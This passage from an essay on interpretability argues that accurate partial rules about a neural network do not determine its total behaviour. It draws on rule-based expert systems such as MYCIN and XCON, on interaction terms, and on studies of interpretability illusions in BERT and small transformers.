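Mutually exclusive rules seem to need the least extra information because their conditions already contain it. Adding exceptions to the rules in a decision list makes them mutually exclusive. If the address-book rule comes first and the link rule second, the link rule becomes "if the message contains a link and the sender is not in the address book, it is spam". The money rule then needs two exceptions, and the last rule in a list of fifty would need 49. Without its exception, the link rule does not accurately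 describe what the filter does with links, even though it appears word for word in the program.

McMillan, Mozer and Smolensky, in *The Connectionist Scientist Game*, call a function rule-based only if explicit, mutually exclusive rules describe it completely. When they generated examples to train RuleNet, a network designed to learn such rules, they left out every input that met the conditions of more than one rule. This removes the problem of selection, or deciding which rule governs an input when several could apply.

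Voting has a different weakness, which is that a rule's effect depends on which other rules are in the set. Suppose someone adds the rule "if the message contains a web address, it is spam". It matches nearly the same messages as the link rule, so it adds almost no information, but links now get two votes.

Weighted addition comes closest to a literal sum. Suppose a link has a weight of 1, a request for money 1, and a friend as sender −3. A link then adds 1 to the total of any message, whatever else is in it. In a stranger's message with no request for money, the link raises the total from 0 to 1, and the filter marks the message as spam. In a friend's message with no request for money, it raises the total from −3 to −2, which doesn't change the classification. The total is a sum of parts, but the threshold makes each part's effect on the output depend on the others.

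### The claim that rules are modular

People who built expert systems, programs meant to do the work of a human specialist, often praised rules for their modularity. The AI researcher Randall Davis defined a highly modular program as one in which any unit can be added, deleted or replaced without causing unexpected changes to the others. Davis pointed out that rules in a production system don't call each other. Only the contents of working memory determine which rule comes next. Many systems therefore still behave more or less reasonably as rules are removed one after another, whereas removing a procedure from an ordinary program usually cripples it.

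Heckerman and Horvitz argued in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems* (2013, first presented in 1986) that praise for the modularity of rules confuses two properties. Syntactic modularity means that one can add or delete a rule without rewriting the others, and the program will still run. Semantic modularity means that the other rules also remain correct. Heckerman and Horvitz accepted that rules are syntactically modular by design, and that rules of logic are semantically modular too. For example, "If A and B are parallel lines, they do not intersect" stays true unless someone adds a rule that contradicts it.

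The second concession covers rules that state facts, but many rules in production systems are instructions, such as "add -ed", which are neither true nor false. If a programmer adds the "went" rule to a program that prefers the most specific rule, the "-ed" rule no longer applies to "go", although its wording is unchanged. The programmer intended this change, so it would not count as unexpected here. In a program with thousands of rules, it is harder to see which ones a new rule will override.

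### MYCIN and the strength of a rule

Heckerman and Horvitz criticized rules in which the evidence supports a conclusion without proving it. Their example was MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. According to Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* (2016), Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan developed a method for MYCIN in the mid-1970s that became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems.

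Each rule carries a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1. It measures how much the evidence should change belief in a hypothesis, not how strong the resulting belief should be. If two rules support the same hypothesis with positive factors x and y, the combined factor is x + y − xy, so two factors of 0.5 give 0.75. Heckerman and Horvitz (1987) describe the result as the factor for a hypothetical rule that has both pieces of evidence in its condition.

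Nobody wrote that combined rule, though, or checked its factor with a doctor. The formula computes it from two factors that a specialist estimated separately, and this works only if the right factor for one piece of evidence doesn't depend on what is already known. Heckerman and Horvitz wrote the assumption as an equation:

CF(H, E, e) = CF(H, E, nothing)

H is the hypothesis, E is the new evidence and e is any earlier evidence. To test the equation, they needed to calculate the correct certainty factor (CF). They started from the likelihood ratio λ, which is the probability of E if H is true divided by the probability of E if H is false, given e in both cases. One conversion consistent with MYCIN's way of combining factors is CF = (λ − 1)/λ when λ is at least 1, and CF = λ − 1 when it is at most 1. Evidence that is equally likely whether H is true or false has λ = 1 and a factor of 0.

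They then applied this to an example with urns. Someone holds one of three urns, each equally likely. Urn 1 contains equal numbers of white and black balls, urn 2 only white balls and urn 3 only black ones. The person draws a ball, puts it back and draws again. The task is to choose the factor for the rule "if the ball is black, the person has urn 1".

- If black comes on the first draw, urn 1 had a probability of 1/2 of producing it. The alternative is urn 2, which never gives black, or urn 3, which always does. These are equally likely, so together they also give 1/2. The ratio λ is 1 and the correct factor is 0.
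- If black comes after a white ball, the white ball has already ruled out urn 3. The only alternative left is urn 2, which never gives black. The ratio is infinite and the correct factor is 1.

So the rule has no single correct strength, because it should be 0 or 1 depending on what another rule's evidence has already established.

The consequences are worse when a program combines rules. By the same calculation, "if the ball is white, the person has urn 1" also has a factor of 0 on a first draw. A program that stores both rules combines their factors into 0. After one white and one black ball, it still gives urn 1 a probability of one in three, although only urn 1 could have produced both colours. Each rule is correct for a single draw, but combining them misses the entire effect of seeing both colours. This is an extreme case of interaction, the part of a joint effect that the separate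 effects do not account for.

Fixed factors are sometimes correct. Suppose there are only two urns, one with a white and two black balls and the other with two white and one black, and the person again puts each ball back. However many draws came before, a white ball has a probability of 1/3 from the first urn and 2/3 from the second, so λ is 0.5 and the factor for the first urn is −0.5. Heckerman and Horvitz reported a proof that fixed factors work in this kind of case only if the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. When there are three or more rival hypotheses, as there usually are in medical diagnosis, a hypothesis can be false in several ways, and each new piece of evidence changes their relative probabilities.

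The same trouble arises when one piece of evidence bears on two hypotheses. Mr Holmes hears from a neighbour that his burglar alarm has gone off. He recalls that an earthquake set it off last time, and then hears on the radio that there has been another. The alarm now points to the earthquake, whereas without the radio report it would have pointed more to a burglar. The rules "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglar" and "if the alarm sounds, there was an earthquake" therefore each need a strength that depends on what else Mr Holmes knows.

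Buchanan and Shortliffe had themselves written that many of MYCIN's rules lacked this kind of modularity. Heckerman and Horvitz showed that the assumption can seldom be strictly true, but they did not measure how often it led MYCIN to a wrong diagnosis. An error in a certainty factor need not change which diagnosis ranks first. Even where the factors are wrong, MYCIN's output follows exactly from its rules and its formula. The rules fail to add up in the sense that, combined, they may not give what a well-informed doctor would believe.

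As a remedy, Heckerman and Horvitz recommended influence diagrams, which record which facts directly affect which others. For Mr Holmes, the diagram stores the probability of an alarm for each of the four combinations of burglary and earthquake, so it includes their interaction. If he remembers that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour may be playing a prank, he only has to revise the probabilities for the phone call. But the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts that affect the same event. Ten yes-or-no causes of an alarm would require 1,024 probabilities, unless someone finds a way to specify them with fewer numbers.

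### Eight years of R1 and XCON

McDermott's program R1 was a rule-based system in commercial use. Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX-11/780 computers with so many options that most orders were unique. R1 checked each order, added missing parts and produced diagrams of how the 90 or so components should fit together. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three possible paths at each step.

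The R1 prototype of April 1979 could configure simple orders with about 250 rules. By September it had about 750, and McDermott was surprised that special situations needed twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Six experts at Digital then checked its work on 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. From May to December 1980, staff at Digital's plants filed problem reports on about 40% of the orders. Some of the reports were mistaken and others were caused by bad data, but about two in five of them were due to wrong or missing rules. McDermott's explanation was that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders.

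R1's growth is good evidence for one kind of modularity, the syntactic kind. R1 had about 500 rules after a rewrite in 1980 and about 850 by the end of that year. The additions included ways to handle incomplete orders and customers' special requests. Nobody had planned for either, but McDermott reports that both needed almost no change to the existing rules.

Reading one of R1's rules on its own could still be misleading. In the early version, each subtask's group of rules included one that checked whether the subtask was finished. Its conditions were so general that they also held while work remained. It fired last only because OPS's conflict-resolution strategy prefers special cases, so every more specific rule fired first. The rule itself did not include the condition "when nothing else applies", and with a different strategy R1 could have left subtasks unfinished.

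McDermott also found that adding rules piece by piece had made R1's rules convoluted and hard for people to follow. The 1980 rewrite reduced them from 750 to 500, and about 150 of the rules disappeared because the programmers removed duplicates, found more general rules and simplified R1's strategies. The problem returned on a larger scale. In *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987) reported that the program, by then called XCON, had grown to 6,200 rules over seven years, that about half of them changed every year, and that changing them was becoming harder. Digital designed a new rule language, RIME, to make the next version easier to maintain.

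Yen and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty with large rule-based systems to rules whose function nobody has clearly specified. They wanted programmers to specify control explicitly instead of relying on hidden conflict-resolution strategies. *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) explains that the maintenance problem also led to Ripple Down Rules. In the basic form of this method, a specialist, such as a doctor, adds a correction to the rule that gave the wrong answer, without needing a programmer. The program checks the correction only when that rule would have applied, so other cases keep their old answers.

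XCON's results improved after 1980, and in 1987 Soloway and colleagues called its performance satisfactory. Lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put its accuracy at 95–98% and the number of orders it had processed by 1986 at 80,000. One would also expect many rules to change at a company that keeps changing its products, so the 50% figure doesn't measure only entanglement. But the engineers' difficulty shows that people can have every rule in writing and still not see at a glance what the rules do together.

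### What a complete set of rules guarantees

Digital's engineers could work out what XCON would do with an order by running it or tracing the cycle by hand, and they could find the rule behind any mistake. The total behaviour of a rule-based system can be derived in this sense because the rules, the procedure and the defaults are all written down, and only these, the input and any random choices affect the output. The derivation may be long, and because production systems can carry out any computation, there is no general method for determining whether one will stop on a given input. But if it does stop, anyone who follows the procedure will reach the same output as the program.

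The regularities that researchers observe in a neural network are not guaranteed to add up to a full account of its behavior. The network follows an exact procedure that operates on units and weights and does not use the researchers' rules. The philosopher Paul Cilliers argued that the rules of a system have to connect cleanly, so that one rule can use what another produces, whereas the patterns in complex systems such as brains and languages overlap and have no clear borders. He nevertheless saw no reason why the neural networks then in practical use could not be reduced to rules, since they have definite inputs and outputs.

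He may be right that some set of rules would reproduce any such network. But the rules researchers have collected so far may not be that set, and they come without a procedure for combining them. When a text is about Montreal, GPT-2's general pattern for Canadian cities favours "English", while its pattern for Montreal suppresses it. If these were rules in XCON, an engineer could look up the strategy and find that the more specific one goes first. GPT-2 has no such strategy to look up, so researchers have to use its weights or experiments to work out what it does when both patterns match.

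## What it takes for partial rules to add up

The patterns researchers find in GPT-2 would determine everything it does only if four further conditions held. A network small enough to check by hand shows how predictions go wrong when these conditions don't hold.

### Four conditions

Besides its domain, a partial rule has a prediction and an error rate. The prediction can be a whole output ("the next token is 'English'") or a contribution to one ("the probability of 'English' goes up"). The error rate is the share of inputs in the domain for which the prediction is wrong. It depends on how often each input occurs, so the same rule can have different error rates on newspaper text and computer code.

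In *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026) similarly define an explanation as a simple model that closely matches a network on a suitable region of the possible inputs. A global explanation covers the network's overall behaviour, and a local one covers a single input or its close neighbours. Partial rules lie anywhere between the two.

Suppose that researchers have a set of partial rules with no errors. The rules fix the network's total behaviour if four conditions hold:

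1. **Domains.** For any input, the researchers can tell which rules apply without running the network.
2. **Coverage.** Every possible input falls in the domain of at least one rule.
3. **Selection.** Where domains overlap and the rules disagree, the researchers know which rule prevails.
4. **Combination.** Where several effects occur together, the researchers know how the effects combine into one output.

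When all four conditions hold, anyone can take an input, find the rules that apply, select or combine them, and arrive at the output. Rule-based systems are designed to meet these conditions, and they meet the last two through conflict resolution or a formula such as MYCIN's.

The condition on domains is easy to overlook because a rule often sounds more definite than it is. For example, the rule "Verbs like 'spring' form their past tense like 'sprang'" has no clear domain until someone specifies which verbs are like "spring". If we can only find out by checking whether the network forms a verb's past tense that way, we can't use the rule to predict what the network will do.

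Real partial rules have errors, and a low error rate gives little assurance that a rule is right where it overlaps with another. Suppose a rule is right on 99% of its domain, and 1% of its domain overlaps with another rule's. It could be wrong on the entire overlap and still be right 99% of the time. This happened in the earlier example of two features that shared one number.

### A network that two exact rules do not determine

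Take this network, in which a and b are each 0 or 1:

y = a + b − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

The network has a single hidden unit, which receives a + b − 1, and the ReLU turns negative values into zero. The inputs also connect directly to the output. Two rules describe the network without error on their domains.

| a | b | Hidden unit | Network's output | "If b = 0, y = a" | "If a = 0, y = b" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
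| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | does not apply |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | does not apply | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | does not apply | does not apply |

The two rules cover three of the four inputs. Their domains are clear, and they agree at (0,0), where they overlap. Neither applies at (1,1), so anyone who wants a prediction there has to extend them beyond their domains. Without their conditions, the rules become "y = a" and "y = b". Both give 1, so a vote gives 1, while adding them as contributions to a total gives 2. The network computes exclusive or, so its output is 0.

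More tests on the three covered inputs would not help, because the hidden unit is at zero on all of them. If we replace the 2 in the formula with any number k, the network still follows both rules exactly, but its output at (1,1) becomes 2 − k. With k = 0 the network adds, with k = 1 it matches the vote, and with k = 100 it gives −98. A researcher can calculate the right answer without testing (1,1), but only by looking up the weight, because the two rules don't determine it.

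### Interaction terms

The gap between the sum and the actual output has a standard measure. Write f(a, b) for the network's output. Switching on a alone raises the output from 0 to 1, and so does switching on b alone. If these effects added up, f(1,1) would be 2. The interaction is the difference between the actual output and this sum:

interaction = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

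On these four inputs, the network therefore computes f(a, b) = a + b − 2ab. The last term is nonzero only when both inputs are on, which is why neither rule reveals it.

With three inputs, the formula has eight terms:

f(a, b, c) = m₀ + m₁a + m₂b + m₃c + m₁₂ab + m₁₃ac + m₂₃bc + m₁₂₃abc

The term m₀ is the output when everything is off. Three terms belong to single inputs, three to pairs, and one to all three together. In general there is one term for every subset of the inputs. If S is the set of inputs that are on, then:

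f(S) = the sum of m(T) over every subset T of S

The term m(T) is the output when exactly the inputs in T are on, minus the terms for all smaller subsets of T. A set of n inputs has 2^n subsets, so the expansion has 2^n terms. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, there is one baseline term, 20 terms for single inputs, 190 for pairs and 1,048,365 for larger groups.

The expansion has as many terms as there are combinations of inputs, so for an arbitrary function it is just another way to write out the full table. It saves work when most of the terms are zero. If someone knew that no group of three or more of the 20 inputs interacted beyond their pairwise effects, 211 tests would be enough: one with every input off, one for each input alone, and one for each pair. The other million or so outputs could be calculated by adding the terms from those tests.

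Without that knowledge, adding pair terms can make a prediction worse. For example, suppose a function of three inputs gives 1 when an odd number of them are on and 0 otherwise. Each single term is 1 and each pair term is −2. When all three inputs are on, the single terms add up to 3, and the pair terms bring the total to −3. The correct output is 1, so the estimate is off by 2 without the pair terms and by 4 with them. A trained network need not behave like this, but we can't rule it out from data on singles and pairs alone.

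The same counting applies when the inputs are features inside a language model. Bricken and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a single layer and found 4,096 features, which form almost 8.4 million pairs. Most of those pairs may never interact or occur together, but someone has to find out which ones do.

### Forces, chemicals and amplifiers

In *Of the Composition of Causes*, a chapter of his *System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill distinguished effects that add from effects that do not. If one force pushes a body north and another pushes it east, the body ends up where it would have been if the forces had acted one after the other. Mill used "composition of causes" for all cases in which the joint effect is the sum of the separate effects. He contrasted these cases with chemical combinations. Water has none of the properties of hydrogen or oxygen, and in his day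 nobody could predict the result of a new chemical combination without trying it.

Mill also noticed that effects can add up and still leave no visible change. If a stream fills a reservoir as fast as a drain empties it, the water level stays the same, although both have their full effect. Similarly, the two features that shared one number contributed 1 and −1, for a total of 0. The exclusive-or network also gives 0 when both inputs are on, but there the separate effects are 1 and 1, so adding them would wrongly predict 2.

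Mill thought that composition generally holds in nature. Where it fails, he expected that the new laws found in simple combinations would themselves add up in more complex ones, so a science could start from a moderate number of fairly simple combinations. In terms of the expansion, this amounts to hoping that singles, pairs and perhaps triples are enough. Mill based his view on physics and physiology, and it may or may not carry over to trained networks.

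The philosopher Max Kistler objects in *The Material Mind* that people learn even addition from experience. Before anyone had weighed things together, nobody could have known that two one-kilogram bags of flour would together weigh two kilograms. Transformers are unusual because their designers built in the step that adds each layer's output to the running total, so nobody needs an experiment to confirm it. But later layers use that total in non-additive ways, which researchers have to work out for each network.

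A more detailed account comes from Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, who asks when a property of a whole is nothing more than an aggregate of the properties of its parts. The property has to meet four conditions:

- It stays the same when parts change places or similar parts replace them.
- It changes only in amount, not in kind, when someone adds or removes parts.
- It stays the same when someone takes the system apart and regroups the parts.
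- The parts do not help or hinder each other in producing it.

Mass meets all four conditions, at least in ordinary circumstances. An ordered list of rules fails the rearrangement condition. The exclusive-or network fails the last one because each input reverses the effect of the other.

An aggregate can be a product rather than a sum. In Wimsatt's example, a chain of ideal amplifiers, the total amplification is the product of the separate ones. Amplifiers that multiply a signal by 2 and by 3 together multiply it by 6, in either order. By the formula above, their interaction is 6 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 2. In decibels, a logarithmic scale, the effects add and the interaction is zero. Some interactions therefore depend on the scale. The interaction in exclusive or does not, because each input still reverses the effect of the other however the two outputs are relabelled.

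Even for the amplifiers, order is irrelevant only under assumptions that are easy to forget. Wimsatt points out that their order matters if some of them are connected side by side instead of in a single chain. It can matter even in a chain, because real amplifiers distort very weak and very strong signals. He concludes that unqualified aggregates are mostly an illusion, which comes from idealising systems and not trying enough variations.

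A system that fails these conditions can still be explained. Wimsatt (1997), in *Aggregativity*, argues that a property can depend on how the parts fit together and still be explained in terms of those parts. He builds on the biologist Richard Levins's distinction between composed and evolved systems. In a composed system, such as an electronic circuit, an engineer can study each part in isolation, and the arrangement then determines what the whole does. In an evolved system, the parts developed together, and it may be unclear what the parts are.

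XCON is a composed system in this sense, although its rules aren't an aggregate. The four conditions for partial rules are less demanding than Wimsatt's, because they allow any amount of interaction as long as somebody knows what it is. A trained network looks more like an evolved system, because training adjusts all the weights together and nobody assigns functions to the parts.

### Explaining how the parts combine

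Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, turn the need for a combining rule into a test that a regulator could apply. To explain a model, someone divides it into parts, writes a hypothesis about what each part does, and gives evidence for each hypothesis, such as a derivation or an ablation. They then do the same for every place where the parts' outputs meet, until they reach the model's final output.

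They write that "Composition itself requires explanation." Their example is a model of medical risk with two explained parts, one that computes a risk factor from age and one that computes a risk factor from blood pressure. For a patient whose factors are 2 and 3, the model's output could be 5 if it adds them, 6 if it multiplies them, and something else if there is an interaction term.

Merry and colleagues therefore distinguish structural coverage, which means every component has an explanation, from compositional coverage, which means every combination of components has one. Both concern the model's components, whereas coverage in the four conditions concerns its inputs. If the evidence for a hypothesis comes from a narrow set of inputs, every component may have an explanation that fails on most untested inputs.

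Decision trees pass the test. Each path from the root to a leaf is a rule, exactly one path matches any input, and the output is the value at that leaf. A linear regression with five variables passes too, because its five contributions add up. With 10,000 variables, the contributions still add up, but Merry and colleagues doubt that knowing this would help anyone understand the model. They require an explanation to be accurate and to serve some audience and purpose, so explaining the large regression would require meaningful groups of variables, which may not exist.

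They apply the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease and stroke risk used by about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. It has 12 predictors, such as smoking and diabetes, and three interaction terms, two of which let the effects of diabetes and of blood pressure vary with age. Their explanation has 12 hypotheses about single predictors, four about groups of them, and one about how everything combines. If all 12 predictors were yes-or-no questions, a full expansion would have 4,096 terms. PREDICT's designers left nearly all of these out of the model, so anyone who reads its formula knows that they are zero, but nobody has that assurance about the interactions in a trained network.

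Merry and colleagues conclude that finding the meaningful parts of a dense network, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, is intractable because there are so many candidates. A network with four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units and one output has 336 connections, and about 10^101 subsets of them are candidate parts. That number alone does not show that the task is intractable, because a search needn't try every subset. Researchers found the induction circuit in networks with far more connections. The test is also meant as a sufficient condition for explainability, so a network that nobody has managed to explain in this way may still be explainable.

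### How slowly coverage can grow

Merry and colleagues suggest that one could report what share of a model's structure has an explanation, say 90%, but warn that it is hard to know beforehand which part is most important to explain. Measuring the share of inputs explained raises a similar problem, because researchers tend to find common patterns before rare ones.

Some arithmetic shows how far this can mislead. Suppose that a million rules with separate domains would describe a network completely, and that the share of inputs under rule k is proportional to 1/k. The most common rule then covers about 7% of inputs, the next half as much, the one after that a third as much, and so on. If researchers find the rules in order, their coverage grows like this:

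| Rules found | Share of inputs covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 20% |
| 100 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each tenfold increase in the number of rules adds 16 percentage points of coverage. The first thousand rules cover just over half of the inputs, and covering the last 16% takes 900,000 rules.

The assumption is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. If the shares fell in proportion to 1/k² instead, the first 1,000 rules would cover 99.9% of inputs. Word frequencies in ordinary text fall roughly as 1/k, which makes the slower decline plausible for language but doesn't show that rules behave the same way. In either case, the share of typical inputs covered is a poor measure of what the missing rules could do. A model might give dangerous instructions on one input in ten million, and rules that cover 99.9% of inputs could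 still miss that one.

### The argument step by step

The case against treating partial rules as a full description runs as follows:

1. A partial rule gives a network's output, or a contribution to it, for the inputs in its domain. It implies nothing about other inputs.
2. Total behaviour includes the output for every input, whether the input lies in no known domain, in one, or in several.
3. Networks that obey all the known rules can still give different outputs for an input outside every known domain.
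4. For an input in several domains, the output also depends on how the network selects among the rules or combines their effects.
5. The builders of a rule-based system specify the domains, the default, the selection and the combination. Nobody specifies them for a trained network, so researchers have to discover them.
6. A collection of accurate partial rules therefore does not by itself determine a trained network's total behaviour.

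Premises 1 and 2 follow from the definitions. The exclusive-or network proves that premise 3 is possible, because k can take any value without breaking either rule. Premise 4 holds whenever the rules disagree or give only contributions. Premise 5 is the most disputable, since researchers may already have discovered a good deal about selection and combination in a particular network, which would weaken the conclusion for that network.

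The argument also doesn't show how often the missing information changes an output. A critic could accept every step and still claim that it rarely does. Testing that claim requires measurements, for example of how often a list of text patterns picks the wrong pattern when several match.

### Is every network a set of rules anyway?

One objection is that some set of rules always adds up to the whole. Any function with finitely many inputs can be written as a lookup table, and each row is a rule that covers one input. The table for exclusive or has four rows, which together cover every input without overlapping. The objection also applies to language models, since their total behaviour can be written as a finite table.

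A more interesting version of the objection replaces the table with a decision tree. Aytekin (2022), in *Neural Networks are Decision Trees*, argued that a network can be written exactly as a tree, and *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) gives a formal theorem for every feedforward ReLU network. Once we know which ReLU units are on and which are at zero, the rest of the calculation is just multiplying by fixed weights and adding. A tree can therefore branch on one unit after another, and each leaf needs only one linear formula.

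For the exclusive-or network, the tree asks one question and gives two rules:

- If a + b is greater than 1, then y = 2 − a − b.
- Otherwise, y = a + b.

These rules meet all four conditions, and they hold for fractions as well as for 0 and 1. So the objection is right that a network can equal a short set of readable rules. But these two rules come from the weights, and nobody would get them by adding up "if b = 0, y = a" and "if a = 0, y = b".

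The trees quickly become enormous as networks grow. Lee and Jaakkola (2019), in *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks*, showed that M neurons can represent a tree with 2^M leaves, which is 1,024 leaves for ten neurons and about 10^154 for 512. Many combinations of "on" and "off" may never occur in a given network, so its tree can be much smaller, but finding out which ones occur is itself a large task.

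Monke, Fresz and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees*, developed a faster conversion method and extended the theory to convolutional and recurrent networks, which people often use for images and sequences. They note that earlier work left gaps, such as omitting the constant that most units add to their sum. Their trees are exact when each unit's activation function consists of straight pieces, as the ReLU does, and approximate otherwise. But every question in a tree can involve a weighted sum of many inputs, so they acknowledge that the trees may be too complex to understand. They use the trees to calculate how much each input matters, and they report that image tasks can still be too large for the method. These exact conversions don't cover attention, which multiplies activations by one another.

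The table and the tree show that a complete set of rules exists. This is consistent with premise 6, which is about the rules researchers have collected by studying parts of the behaviour. To fill in the lookup table for a language model, researchers would have to run the model on every row. A table made that way can't predict anything, because each entry records an output already observed.

### Can enough accurate rules justify an inference to the rest?

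Another objection is that researchers don't have to test every case, since scientists rarely do. If thousands of partial rules have held up, it may seem reasonable to expect the rest of the network to behave the same way.

Random sampling can support a general claim about a network's behaviour without a theory of how the network works. If researchers draw 3,000 inputs at random from a model's everyday use and their description is right every time, they can be 95% confident that the description's error rate on such inputs is below about 0.1%. However, the inputs must be a random sample of the ones the claim is about. Collections of partial rules seldom rest on such a sample, since researchers often pick the cases that are easiest to analyse.

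Random testing is also a poor way to check rare combinations of features. If two features occur together on one input in 10,000, a sample of 3,000 has a 74% chance of including no such input. A description that is wrong on every such input but right on all others would therefore most likely get a perfect score. The researchers' estimate of the overall error rate would still be accurate, but it wouldn't predict how often the description fails on inputs deliberately written to contain both features.

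Adding more rules of the same kind does not fix this. Someone who knows the exact effect of each of 20 on/off inputs on its own knows the output for only 21 of more than a million possible combinations. *The Material Mind* makes the same point about chemistry: how chlorine combines with sodium and with hydrogen does not logically imply how it combines with silver. Wimsatt compares the mistake to approximating a curve by a straight line near one point and then concluding that the whole curve is straight. Merry and colleagues hold that experiments can show that a hypothesis is consistent with the observed behaviour, but not that it must hold on unusual inputs. They still consider evidence from the relevant range of inputs good enough for many practical purposes.

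Induction works better when it generalizes from observed combinations. Engineers can predict the joint effect of two forces that nobody has applied together, because people have tested the law for adding forces on a vast number of other pairs. Researchers could look for a similar law in a network by sampling pairs of features that occur together and measuring their interactions. If the effects nearly added up in 200 randomly chosen pairs, that would be a better reason to trust a prediction about the next pair than another thousand rules about single features would be.

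## Rules that hold only on the inputs where they were found

A partial rule, including a law about how effects combine, is of little use to someone who can't tell which inputs it covers. The first of the four conditions therefore requires researchers to know a rule's domain without running the network. In practice, they often find a rule on one collection of texts and then state it as if it applied to any text.

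### Precision and coverage

Explanations differ in how many inputs they are meant to cover. Fossemò and colleagues, for instance, fitted logical rules to neural networks that had learned people's preferences among recipes. Their global rules had to work for any two recipes, and their local rules only near a given case.

Local explanations often leave it unclear how far "near" extends. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin addressed this in *Anchors* (2018) by giving each explanation an explicit condition. They start from one input x and the model's output for it, f(x). An anchor is a condition A that x meets and that nearly fixes the output, whatever the rest of the input looks like. Two numbers describe it:

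precision of A = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for inputs z that meet A

coverage of A = the probability that an input meets A

The condition A defines the rule's domain, and precision is 1 minus the rule's error rate. Coverage here is the share of inputs that fall in a single rule's domain.

Suppose a model labels texts as positive or negative, and the rule is "if the text contains 'great', the label is positive".

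| Texts | Condition | Texts that meet it | Labelled positive | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 film reviews | contains "great" | 500 | 475 | 95% | 5% |
| the same reviews | contains "great" but not "not" | 440 | 436 | 99% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 messages to a help desk | contains "great" | 200 | 120 | 60% | 2% |

Narrowing the condition usually raises precision and lowers coverage. The last row uses the same model and rule as the first, but the texts now include help-desk messages like "Great, the charger has broken again". The rule seems to apply to these too, because any message can be checked for the word "great". But the rule is 95% accurate on film reviews that contain "great", and its wording leaves out "film reviews".

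### One neuron and several collections of text

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how easily this happens with single neurons. BERT, a language model from 2018, can represent a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron in its last layer. The researchers ran several collections of sentences through BERT and read the sentences that activated each neuron most.

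Among 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 was most active on questions about the meaning of songs, such as "Mad World" by Tears for Fears. Among 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, the ones that activated it most began with dates and reported events, such as a football club's talks about a new stadium. Among 198,085 sentences from novels, the ones that activated it most described people handling objects, such as a man taking a walkie-talkie out of his coat. A researcher with only one of these collections would have seen a clear pattern and had no reason to doubt it.

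To see how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues added a fourth collection and picked 25 neurons at random. Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set came from the top of a neuron's list or was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and in 14% of the random ones. But the patterns changed with the collection, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

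The annotators also found patterns in 82% of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody expects to represent anything. This is partly because BERT places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction often come from one cluster and share a topic. Each collection also occupies its own part of the space, so the cluster farthest along a given direction changes from one collection to the next. The shared topic may therefore describe the cluster and have little to do with the neuron.

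This shows that "neuron 221 detects questions about songs" is false as a general rule, although "among Quora questions, neuron 221 is most active on questions about songs" fairly summarizes the observations. BERT's neurons may still have general roles. A neuron's top ten sentences out of tens of thousands are an extreme sample, and they could hide a steady but weak relation to some concept.

### Simplified models that match until the inputs change

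Putting a simplified description into the network and seeing whether its output stays the same is a more demanding check than reading examples. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, using small transformers trained on 200,000 sequences of brackets such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket nested at most ten deep. The models were tested on predicting the right closing bracket when its opening bracket was at least ten positions back.

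An attention head scores earlier tokens by comparing a vector from the current position, the query, with a vector from each earlier position, the key. Friedman and colleagues simplified the queries and keys in the second layer in two ways: they kept only a few main directions, or they replaced each vector with the centre of the nearest cluster. They calculated the directions and clusters from 1,000 training sequences. A third simplification used no data and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring token.

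| Test sequences | Original network | With only a few directions | With attention only to the top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar arrangements of brackets | Always right | Nearly always the same prediction, even with four directions | Close match |
| New arrangements | Nearly always right | Often a different prediction | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% right | Often a different prediction | Slightly more accurate than the original |

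The few directions captured coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. This was enough for familiar sequences, but the original network relied on finer differences to handle new ones. The simplified version failed on arrangements that the network could handle, whereas the third simplification did better than the network on deep nesting. So no simple correction works, such as assuming that a network will always do a little worse on new inputs than its description predicts.

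Friedman and colleagues then trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character of Java code, and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. There was no visible gap on Java code with deeper nesting, perhaps because other clues in real code help identify the right bracket. The gap was largest when they simplified a head that seems to copy earlier words, as an induction head does. The simplified and original models then agreed on 75% of repeated words in Java and on as few as 61% in an unfamiliar language. These are all small models, and each simplification changed only one component, so the size of the gap in a large language model is an open question.

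### A feature with holes in its domain

Sparse autoencoder features seem a better basis for rules than single neurons. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested these features on identifying a word's first letter, a task with known answers. They used Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and autoencoders that Google DeepMind had trained on it.

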